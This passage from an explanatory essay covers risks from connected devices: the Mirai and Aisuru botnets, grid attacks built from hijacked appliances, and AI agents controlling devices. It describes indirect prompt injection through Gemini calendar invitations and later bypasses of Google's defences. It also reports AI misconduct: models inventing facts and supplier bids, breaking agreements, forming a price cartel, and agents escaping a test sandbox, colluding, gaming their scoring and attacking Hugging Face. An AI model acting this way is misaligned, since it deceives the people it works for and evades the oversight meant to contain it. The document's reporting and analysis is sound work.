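A more recent example is the Automated Impella Controller, a bedside computer that runs a small pump inside the hearts of seriously ill patients. According to the FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*, a software error can force the controller to restart when the patient's own heart has produced almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes and the pressure in its left ventricle then changes suddenly. During the restart, the screen goes black without any further alert. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA warns public about Johnson & Johnson heart pump controllers* reported that the fault was linked to two serious injuries and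 one death.

As at Tyler, the error needs an unusual sequence of events that routine testing could easily miss, and it leaves staff without information when they most need it. Reporting has improved. American hospitals have had to report such incidents since a change in the law in 1990, and the FDA warned the public about the controller after one known death, whereas Therac-25 users mostly heard about accidents from one another. But the manufacturer's first remedy was similar to AECL's. It updated the controller's instructions for use, and hospitals didn't have to send anything back. AECL's first remedy, in April 1986, was also an instruction to users, telling them to pull the cap off the up-arrow key and cover the contacts with electrical tape.

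## Mirai, Aisuru and the power grid: ordinary devices taken over in large numbers

A faulty Therac-25 could injure only the patient lying under it. Connected devices of the same model share their flaws, as Schneier pointed out, so an attacker can take over many at once and give them all the same order. The usual order is to join a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one website or network until it has no capacity left for its real users. Each device sends so little that its owner rarely notices.

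### Cameras with factory passwords

Mirai, the botnet that made this widely known, appeared on 1 August 2016. It contacted internet addresses more or less at random, and when it found a device that accepted remote logins, it tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords, which many owners had never changed. Each newly infected device joined the search, so the botnet at first doubled every 76 minutes and reached nearly 65,000 devices within 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, apart from a peak of about 600,000 that November. These figures come from a study by researchers at Google, Cloudflare, Akamai and several universities. One of the researchers, Bursztein, later retold it for a wider audience in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

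Most of the devices were routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. Computerworld described them as gadgets that most people don't think of as computers, although many run a stripped-down version of Linux. They are much closer to Doctorow's locked computers than to an electric razor, and their factory passwords gave them very little protection.

In September 2016 Mirai's operators attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 620 billion bits a second. According to The Register (2016), the botnet then had about 125,000 devices, so each sent an average of about 5 million bits a second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream. Akamai had been protecting the site free of charge but stopped because the attack was costing it too much. The site was offline for days, until Google took over its protection. Soon afterwards, the French hosting company OVH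 faced nearly a trillion bits a second, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

The best-known attack, on 21 October, hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that turns a name like twitter.com into the number computers need to find the site. Tripwire reported three attacks that day, the first of which disrupted Twitter, Spotify and other services for about two hours. Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 devices took part. The number had looked much higher because ordinary computers that nobody had hijacked added to the traffic by resending their requests when they got no answer.

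For some hours, Mirai kept many people, especially on the American east coast, from finding Twitter's servers, which were running normally. Computerworld's headline that Mirai "almost brought down the internet" is an exaggeration.

Three American men aged 20 and 21 pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating Mirai. They came from the business of hosting and protecting servers for the video game Minecraft, where knocking a rival offline can win customers. They had published the program's code by the start of October 2016, and other people soon used it. The Dyn attack made much of the American web unreachable, but one participant, a minor at the time, later admitted that the group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline.

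### Two million televisions

Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by February 2017, but many later botnets are based on its code. One of the largest is Aisuru, which emerged in late 2024. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that Aisuru had infected between one and four million devices. Its distributors rented out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

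In October 2025 the operators used Aisuru to start a variant called Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A home router normally blocks outside connections to the devices behind it. Kimwolf often got around this through residential proxy networks, which route paying customers' traffic through household devices, in many cases without the owners' knowledge. The Hacker News (2026) put the combined botnet at more than two million Android devices, most of them off-brand televisions.

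The largest attack in Cloudflare's reports came from these devices in November 2025. According to the company's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, it lasted 35 seconds and peaked at 31.4 trillion bits a second. That is about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. If two million devices took part, each sent about 16 million bits a second, which a decent home connection can manage.

Cloudflare blocked the attack automatically. Its network can carry 500 trillion bits a second, and the record attack used about 6% of that. Yoachimik and Pacheco warned that anyone who rented part of Aisuru could "inflict chaos on entire nations". They are right to worry about hospitals and emergency services with weaker defences, but Cloudflare sells protection against these attacks, and nothing on that scale has happened. In documented attacks, infected devices sent so much traffic that they disrupted the American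 internet providers carrying it, which weren't the targets. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had together infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams, routers and the like. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. Investigators seized internet domains and servers that the operators used to control the botnets. Krebs on Security had already identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf, and its sources described the other main suspect as a 15-year-old living in Germany.

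Cloudflare's figures for the year make it hard to say how well the operation worked. The table combines them with quarterly totals from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). The totals cover attacks that flood a network connection, not those that send a website more page requests than it can answer.

| 2026 | Attacks on networks | Attacks above 1 trillion bits a second |
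|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April to June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July to September | 18.2 million | 251 |

The largest attacks became six times as common in the quarter after the operation. They fell by 69% in the next quarter, and Cloudflare (2026) said the March operation may have caused this, though that would be a slow effect. Cloudflare's earlier report on the first half of the year (2026) said a different operation may have reduced traffic after April. In that operation, 21 countries targeted over 75,000 customers of DDoS-for-hire services. Three quarters of data aren't enough to separate the effects of the two operations, or to rule out that the attackers changed their habits. The total number of attacks rose throughout.

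Seizing command servers has a limited effect partly because the infected devices keep the weakness that let the first attacker in, and other botnets compete to infect them. Cloudflare named two newer botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, and in August 2026 it blocked 57 million gigabytes of traffic from Mirai-type programs, ten years after the original appeared. Some countries now ban shared factory passwords on new products, but the bans don't remove older devices from use.

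### Heaters and the frequency of a grid

A flood of data can harm only things that depend on the internet. The devices in these botnets use perhaps 10 watts each, so switching off all three million at once would cut electricity demand by about 30 megawatts (MW), which would barely affect a national grid. A space heater uses about 1,500 watts and an electric water heater about 5,000, and manufacturers now sell both with Wi-Fi. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) asked in *BlackIoT* what would happen if an attacker controlled many thousands of such appliances.

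Grids store little electricity compared with what they deliver, so power stations have to match demand from second to second. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the heavy spinning parts of the generators, which slow down. The generators' speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, so the frequency falls too. The standard formula for how fast it changes at first is

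$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2\,H\,S}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is supply minus demand, and $S$ is the total capacity of the generators that are running. The inertia constant, $H$, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machinery could alone provide the generators' full output. The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning object depends on the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1% releases about 2% of its energy.

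If demand on a 50 Hz grid with $H = 5$ seconds suddenly exceeds supply by 1% of capacity, the frequency starts to fall at $50 \times 0.01 / (2 \times 5) = 0.05$ Hz per second. On a grid with a capacity of 50 gigawatts (GW), that shortfall is 500 MW, the power drawn by about 170,000 heaters of 3 kilowatts each.

Whether that matters depends on how quickly the grid responds. Soltan and colleagues cite European guidelines under which a blackout can hardly be avoided once the frequency drops below 47.5 Hz. At 0.05 Hz a second, the frequency would take 50 seconds to fall that far, and automatic controls start to raise generators' output within a few seconds. A 10% shortfall would leave only five seconds, and a 30% shortfall less than two. These times are also proportional to $H$. Solar panels have no spinning parts and most wind turbines are not directly tied to the grid's frequency, so a grid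 that relies heavily on them tends to have a lower $H$ unless its operators compensate.

Heaters don't normally cause this trouble, because people switch them on at different times. If 170,000 households each ran a 3-kilowatt heater half the time, independently of one another, their total demand would typically differ from its average by only about 0.6 MW. An attacker who switched on all the heaters that happened to be off would add about 255 MW at once, roughly 400 times as much. The heaters are ordinary in both cases, but by switching them on together, a botnet removes the averaging that grid operators rely on.

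Grid operators can also cope with many people switching on appliances at once, if they know about it in advance. When England's World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended in July 1990, demand in Britain jumped by 2,800 MW, equivalent to more than a million kettles. Operators had expected a surge and had power stations ready.

### BlackIoT and its Polish blackout

Soltan and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances, and simulated the effect on the grid. They had no large model suitable for studying frequency, so they used a standard test grid with three generators and 315 MW of demand. When they raised demand by about 30%, the frequency fell so far that protective switches disconnected every generator, and the whole grid shut down in under ten seconds. An attacker would need roughly 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters to raise demand that much.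 Because the test grid is so small, the percentage is more useful than the number of devices.

For the power lines, they used a more realistic model, based on Poland's grid. Physics determines how electricity divides among the lines, so the operator can't send it down whichever line has room. If one line is overloaded and disconnects, its share moves to others, which may then disconnect as well. In a simulation of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% increase in demand started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of demand went unmet. Switching on about 210,000 air conditioners would raise demand by that much, which is equivalent to one air conditioner in each of 1.5% of Polish homes.

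The 2008 result did not hold for the Polish grid of 2004, where the same 1% increase disconnected one line and caused no outage. A 10% increase there cut off 46% of demand. The researchers thought the difference between the two years could be partly due to lines running closer to their limits in 2008.

An attacker could also hijack appliances to make money. In simulation, a 5% rise in peak demand, which would take about a million air conditioners, forced the grid to start expensive reserve generators and raised its running costs by up to 20%. The owner of those generators would profit. In a 2020 presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, researchers developed this idea into a way to manipulate electricity markets.

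### The same attacks with the grid's protections

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise with the grid's defences included. The most important defence is automatic load shedding. If the frequency falls below a set level, relays disconnect blocks of customers to bring demand back into line with supply. The operator chooses these blocks in advance and spares places like hospitals. In the paper's settings, relays disconnect 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, and the total rises to 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.3 Hz.

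They first tried it on the same small test grid, where the comparison is clearest. A 15% jump in demand caused a total blackout without load shedding. With load shedding, the grid cut off 15% of demand, and every generator stayed connected.

They then used a model of a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. The grid's operator cooperated on condition of anonymity.

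| Sudden rise in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Poland 2008: 86% of demand cut off. Poland 2004: no outage | Frequency dips from 60 to 59.875 Hz, no outage |
| 10% | Poland 2004: 46% of demand cut off | Grid sheds 5% of demand and recovers |
| 30% | Small test grid: total blackout | Grid sheds up to 25% of demand and parts of it drift out of step, but no total blackout |

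On this larger grid, a 10% increase in demand would take more than eight million air conditioners, and a 30% increase about 24 million. Huang and colleagues also tested a sudden 30% drop in demand, which made the frequency rise. A quarter of the generation disconnected to prevent damage, and the frequency then settled near 60 Hz. No generators disconnected when they tested an attacker who first raised demand and then cut it sharply, trying to make the grid overshoot.

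The two teams also treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line from their model as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. Real lines can carry some extra current for a while, and the relays that protect them take longer to disconnect them when the overload is small. That delay often gives the rest of the grid time to recover.

Huang and colleagues said the Polish result surprised them. Operators have to run a grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one component, including its largest power station. The Texas grid keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve for this purpose, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW. Huang and colleagues concluded that the Polish grid in the model probably didn't meet the rule, in which case the 86% outage is weak evidence about real grids.

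Huang and colleagues' design is the more realistic of the two, and Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that their own cascades were a worst case because they left out some protections. But many people would lose electricity even without a total blackout, since shedding 5% of demand on an 82 GW grid cuts off about 4 GW. Huang and colleagues also assumed that every protection works as intended and that the hijacked appliances are spread evenly across the grid.

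The first assumption sometimes fails in real grids. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power in a chain of failures that began with rising voltage, and automatic load shedding failed to stop it. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The second assumption also matters. In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Cardenas, Tohid Shekari and Raheem Beyah found that an attacker with detailed knowledge of a grid and its current state could do much more damage than one who acts everywhere at once. That weakens the reassuring 2019 result, though such an attacker needs much better information as well as control of the appliances.

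Grid defences can also improve. In *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor developed ways to choose generator settings in advance so that such an attack does not immediately overload any line, or so that operators can quickly clear any overload.

Taking over that many appliances would also be difficult. Eight million air conditioners in one region is more than twice the number of devices that the four botnets of March 2026 had infected worldwide, and those were largely cameras, routers and televisions. An attacker would need fewer appliances if each drew more power. About 1.2 million electric cars charging at home, at a typical 7 kilowatts, would draw as much as those air conditioners. Zittrain's tethered appliances are also a concern, because an attacker who broke into the servers a manufacturer uses to control its products remotely could control all of them. Soltan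 and colleagues estimated that smart thermostats in North American homes could already control 35 GW of air conditioning in 2018, although that was spread across several separate grids.

### Why the devices can't be counted one at a time

The argument from numbers assumes that each device is separate and harmless, as did the earlier table, which gave 20 billion devices an expected harm of $1 each. That assumption works for toaster fires, because one fire doesn't make another toaster more likely to burn, but not for connected devices that share a weakness. A botnet of two million televisions needs its own entry in the expected-harm formula, with a probability and damage that can't be worked out from how dangerous one television is.

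A large number of devices is dangerous only if someone can command them together and their combined effect exceeds what the target can absorb. Ten billion electric razors with no network connection can't be commanded together. Even when devices can be, adding more may do no harm until they exceed the target's limit. A website that can handle 100 billion bits a second works normally when a botnet sends it 50 billion, and may go offline at 150 billion. The danger of a group can therefore rise steeply with its size, which is hard to predict from studying a single device.

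The argument from kind holds up fairly well here, since the cameras had no goals of their own and people chose every target. But it is little help to the people who lost their internet connection, or to a grid operator trying to judge how much reserve to keep.

The sceptic's best evidence is that ten years of very large botnets have mostly caused outages lasting hours, extortion and cleanup work. Hackers have caused blackouts, but the best-known attack targeted the power companies' control systems rather than appliances. In December 2015 it cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for three hours. Even a much worse blackout would fall far short of the Future of Humanity Institute's threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power for days in freezing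 weather. That is a terrible toll, and several times California's threshold of 50.

None of these attacks needed AI, either. People carried them out with simple programs, and several of those people were barely adults. The attacks show that cheap devices can cause widespread disruption without any frontier model, so AI isn't the only risk worth attention. But the record contains almost no evidence about what an AI system directing such an attack could do.

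Most of the people behind the recorded attacks also had reasons to limit the damage. Someone who sells attacks by the hour needs a working internet to find customers, and an extortionist needs a victim who can still pay. Mirai's creators wanted Minecraft players to switch to another server, which the players could hardly do if the whole network was down.

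## The vending machine and the smart home: appliances run by language models

Mirai's cameras ran a simple program, and people chose every target they attacked. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a language model make the decisions for a shop in a San Francisco office for about a month. The model was one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets stacked on top and an iPad for checkout.

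Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It was told to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It couldn't move anything, so Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the model, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

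Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The model found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused requests for dangerous substances, but it made poor business decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. An employee also questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since nearly all of its customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

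On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that it had no body, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then wrote notes about an imaginary meeting at which security had explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke, and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

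A manager who behaved like this at a hospital pharmacy would be a serious danger, but Claudius could only lose the shop's money and confuse its customers.

### Better profits and worse conduct

The shop did much better in the experiment's second phase. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), credits newer models (Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5), better tools and stricter procedures. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic still gave the model no way to pay, so a person had to check every purchase.

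Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment of customers and tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it miscalculated the revenue still needed to reach a $15,000 quarterly target by about $64. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic thought the supervisor did little good because it ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness because its safety checks were part of the program they were supposed to check.

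Determined customers could still fool the newer models. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the refrigerator. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the set-up, and they talked an agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

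These customers were unusual. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven such machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where people enjoy testing a model's limits. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes happened because the models were trained to be helpful and so ran the business like a friend who wants to be nice.

Later models have been much less nice in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500, and must deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival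 agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In another simulation, according to Futurism, a Claude model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers.

The instructions explain some of this, because under them only the models' bank balance at the end of the year counted. A person playing a business game under that rule might well cheat too. The simulated profits also don't carry over reliably to real business. Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco run by an AI, which had no customers and was losing money fast, according to a report that Slashdot summarised in September 2026. Still, the simulations are a reason not to assume that more competent agents will fail as harmlessly as Claudius did.

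### From a model's words to an open window

A home assistant, like a connected oven that consults a remote model, sends the model the user's request, a list of possible commands and anything it has fetched to help, such as emails or calendar entries. The model can only reply in text, so an ordinary program reads the reply, checks the action against its rules and passes the command to the device.

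The fetched material reaches the model as text, just as the user's request does, so the model can treat a sentence in someone else's email as an instruction from its user. Deliberately planting such a sentence is called indirect prompt injection.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts and a home with connected devices. They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user thanked it, Gemini opened the windows. Other invitations made it switch on the boiler or the lights, delete events, or start a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

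Google had built the assistant from several agents and tried to keep them apart. Only a central model, not the calendar agent, could start the agent that controlled the home. But the calendar agent passed its findings, including the hidden instructions, to the central model, which then started the home agent.

Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios and describe new demonstrations of 11. They argue from these results that phishing (luring the user to a fake website) and a worm that emails itself to the victim's contacts would also work. Another researcher had already demonstrated the remaining scenario, a disinformation attack. Nassi and colleagues rate the risk of each scenario before any new defences.

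| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows, filming the user, stealing emails, the worm |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings, phishing |
| High | Switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user, abusive messages |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper gives the share rated high or above as 73%, although ten of 14 is 71%. The ratings combine how bad the outcome would be with how easy the attack is, and a "critical" rating can describe harm far short of catastrophe. A financial loss counts as critical above $10,000. Opening the windows was rated critical because someone could photograph the people inside, while the risk of burglary was rated one level lower. On the safety scale, Nassi and colleagues reserved the top level for threats to life, such as hijacking a moving car, and none of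 the household scenarios reached it.

For ease of attack, they gave scores from 0 to 3 for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation and user involvement needed, with 3 the easiest. For most of the scenarios the average was

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

and they called anything from 2.4 up "very likely". This measures how little stands in an attacker's way, not how many people are trying. The attacker needs only a laptop and the victim's email address, but the victim's calendar has to accept the invitation, and the victim has to ask the assistant about it. Few homes have windows that open by motor, either.

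### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several layers of defence, including filters that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, added text reminding the model to keep to the user's task, and the removal of suspicious links. The assistant also asks the user to confirm certain risky actions. In a statement printed in the paper, Google wrote that these actions now included controlling devices, and that it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check the defences. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although a boiler had actually been turned on.

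Nassi and colleagues estimated that a similar set of defences would lower the average to about 1.17, just within the "unlikely" range, which ends at 1.2. No scenario would then rate above medium. They didn't test this, but assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation.

That may have been optimistic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Miggo, a security company, had found another way to attack Gemini through a calendar invitation. The hidden instructions looked harmless on their own, so they got past the defences, and Gemini wrote summaries of the user's private meetings into a new event that an attacker could sometimes read. Google fixed this flaw too. Each repair helps, but models still cannot always distinguish their user's instructions from other people's.

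### Where a person can step in

People can intervene at several points between the model and the device, starting with what they connect to the model. Claudius had no means of payment, so nobody could trick it into emptying a bank account. The programmer Simon Willison has a similar rule for private data. As Krebs on Security explained, an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send messages out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft, but also makes the agent less useful.

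The next opportunity is to approve or refuse an action before it happens. Yue told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but this didn't protect her email because nothing outside the model enforced the instruction. Her screenshots show that she then ordered it to stop, but those orders were also only messages to the model, and it didn't follow them. A confirmation is much stronger if the program that passes on the model's commands holds each one until the user agrees, because it then doesn't depend on the model to ask. The user can still approve too readily, as the Therac-25's operators did with the "P" key.

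Some systems act without a person to approve what they do. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used a Claude model to sort incoming problem reports automatically. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report, much like the ones in the calendar invitations, and then exploited several other flaws. The attack installed OpenClaw, with full access to the machine, on thousands of computers whose owners had never asked for it.

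The device itself may also have built-in limits. A boiler normally has a thermostat and a safety cut-out that work the same way whoever switched it on. A motorised window is harder to protect because it is meant to open, and the command is the same whether it comes from the owner or a burglar. Nassi and colleagues suggested a countdown with a cancel button before such actions, and a button to reverse them afterwards. Someone who is away from home may well miss the countdown, and the researchers left it out of their estimate because it relies on the user to notice it.

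### Old speakers with new models

AI assistants have spread quickly into household devices since these experiments. Amazon (2026) announced in October that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using its new Alexa services, and released a $99.99 Echo Dot speaker that can connect directly to lights, locks and thermostats. That figure doesn't show how many people let a model control their homes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that the shopping assistant alone had more than 400 million users in a year. Hively (2026) explained in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Prime members can also use the new Alexa free in an app or on the web, without owning any Amazon device.

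Google is replacing its older assistant with Gemini on home speakers. In *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*, Morgan (2026) reported in July that the company was bringing Gemini's conversational mode to first-generation Google Home speakers, which went on sale in 2016. In *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, Keverenge (2026) described an update that fixed bugs in how Gemini handled follow-up commands and requests to stop the music.

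Other machines may soon be easier to connect to AI models. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) describes a common software link between models and equipment such as laboratory instruments. It works with any company's model, though only a few companies had access to the preview in August. A standard like this saves engineers from writing a new connection for every pairing of model and machine.

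The toaster comparison is hard to apply to these devices because nobody can tell by looking at one what decides its actions. The office refrigerator looked the same whether Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 was setting the prices, and a speaker bought in 2016 to play music can now pass its owner's words to a far more capable model. Anyone judging a device's risk needs to know which model it uses, what it is connected to, and which actions need approval.

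The sceptic can reply that the harm so far has been small. Claudius lost some money and a few tungsten cubes, Yue lost emails, and Nassi and colleagues opened only their own windows. The Cline attack was more serious, but it went through software developers' computers, not appliances. The harm has been small partly because a snack refrigerator gives even a very capable model few ways to do damage. Designers can keep that protection indefinitely by limiting what each appliance can do and what else it can reach.

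The models' incompetence also limited the harm, and that protection is already weakening. In early 2025, Claudius was too confused to make money, honestly or dishonestly. The models that scored highest in the simulation in 2026 could manage thousands of messages over a simulated year without losing track. Some of this improvement supports the sceptic, since better models should also be harder to trick with an onion contract or a calendar invitation. But their owners may also find it harder to catch them cheating.

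Small failures could matter more in large numbers, as they did with the cameras. Anthropic warned that mishaps could spread through an economy in which many agents use similar models and go wrong for similar reasons. Nassi and colleagues point out that attacking more people takes almost no extra work, because the attacker only has to send more invitations. Their method would work poorly against a power grid, though, because the boilers would have to come on within seconds of one another, and each comes on only after its owner asks about the calendar and then says thank you.

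## Dario Amodei's 2026 warning that AI could take over the internet

The calendar attacks reached one household at a time, and only when someone there spoke to the assistant. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of a much larger attack. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, cheap connected devices add to the danger from AI, because a capable system might hijack them.

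The claim has conditions that many headlines left out. Amodei had in mind a swarm like the one that had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, with greater capabilities but "a similar level of misalignment", meaning the gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. Such a swarm could take over the internet by some point between March and September 2027, he claimed, if capabilities kept improving quickly and misalignment did not lessen. He did not predict that a takeover would happen.

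Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press story *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, also blurred what a botnet is by describing it as a network of AI bots linked by malware. In Amodei's sentence, the swarm is the attacker, and the hijacked machines in the botnet need not run any AI.

Amodei doesn't define "taking over". *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers control of the whole internet nearly impossible and thinks it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Amodei's damage figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is probably far too low for a total loss of the internet lasting a few weeks, since the world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. He seems to mean a botnet that is hard to remove and large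 enough to disrupt much of what people use the internet for. The damage he describes would fall short of the Future of Humanity Institute's $10 trillion marker for a global catastrophe, but would exceed California's threshold at least a hundredfold.

### The swarm that attacked Hugging Face

In June, Amodei had written that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the risks to cybersecurity. The July attack made him more worried. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced some safeguards to see the models' full ability. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

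An investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. They divided up the work and tried to manipulate the scoring of their test, and some risked their own scores on experiments that might help the rest. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had also left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, trading answers and ways around their restrictions.

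Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the attack on negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. They are probably right that better containment would have prevented it. But Misra's remark is still a reason for concern, because training that rewards agents for a result can also reward them for breaking into somebody else's computers to get it, much as training rewarded the o3 checkpoint that broke its promise about the file-editing tool.

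Controlling a large part of the internet would be much harder than breaking into one company. A swarm would have to find flaws in a very wide range of software, exploit them on an enormous number of machines, and keep control of those machines while people tried to repair them. There is much more evidence that AI can find the flaws than that it can exploit them on that scale or keep control afterward.

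### Finding the flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could, when directed by a user, find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's developers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found thousands in a few weeks, many of them critical. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's latest public model, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* added that it was unclear whether an attacker could have used the flaws in those systems immediately.

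That uncertainty applies to any count of flaws, because many flaws are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes five multi-step attacks that an unreleased research model worked out. The Chrome and Safari attacks needed a person to click once. The Android attack got past a phone's lock screen, and the Windows attack could stop computers from working but didn't take control of them. Only the Linux attack let an outsider run programs on a machine without its user doing anything, which is what a fast-spreading botnet needs.

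Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits if people think its models are formidable. But outsiders can examine a flaw once the software's developers have fixed it, so it would be hard to exaggerate these results for long. People outside Anthropic have also built serious attacks with AI. Sabin mentions that researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to make a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

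None of these results concerns a router or a security camera. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (late November 2026) comes closest, because appliances as well as servers have firmware, the built-in software that operates a device's hardware. An internal model found a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware is based on, and Anthropic helped to fix it. Nobody had fixed the flaw for 18 years, although companies that run servers can afford good engineers. Cheap household devices get much less scrutiny, so they are probably easier targets, but this result doesn't show how a model would do against thousands of different brands.

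### From single flaws to millions of machines

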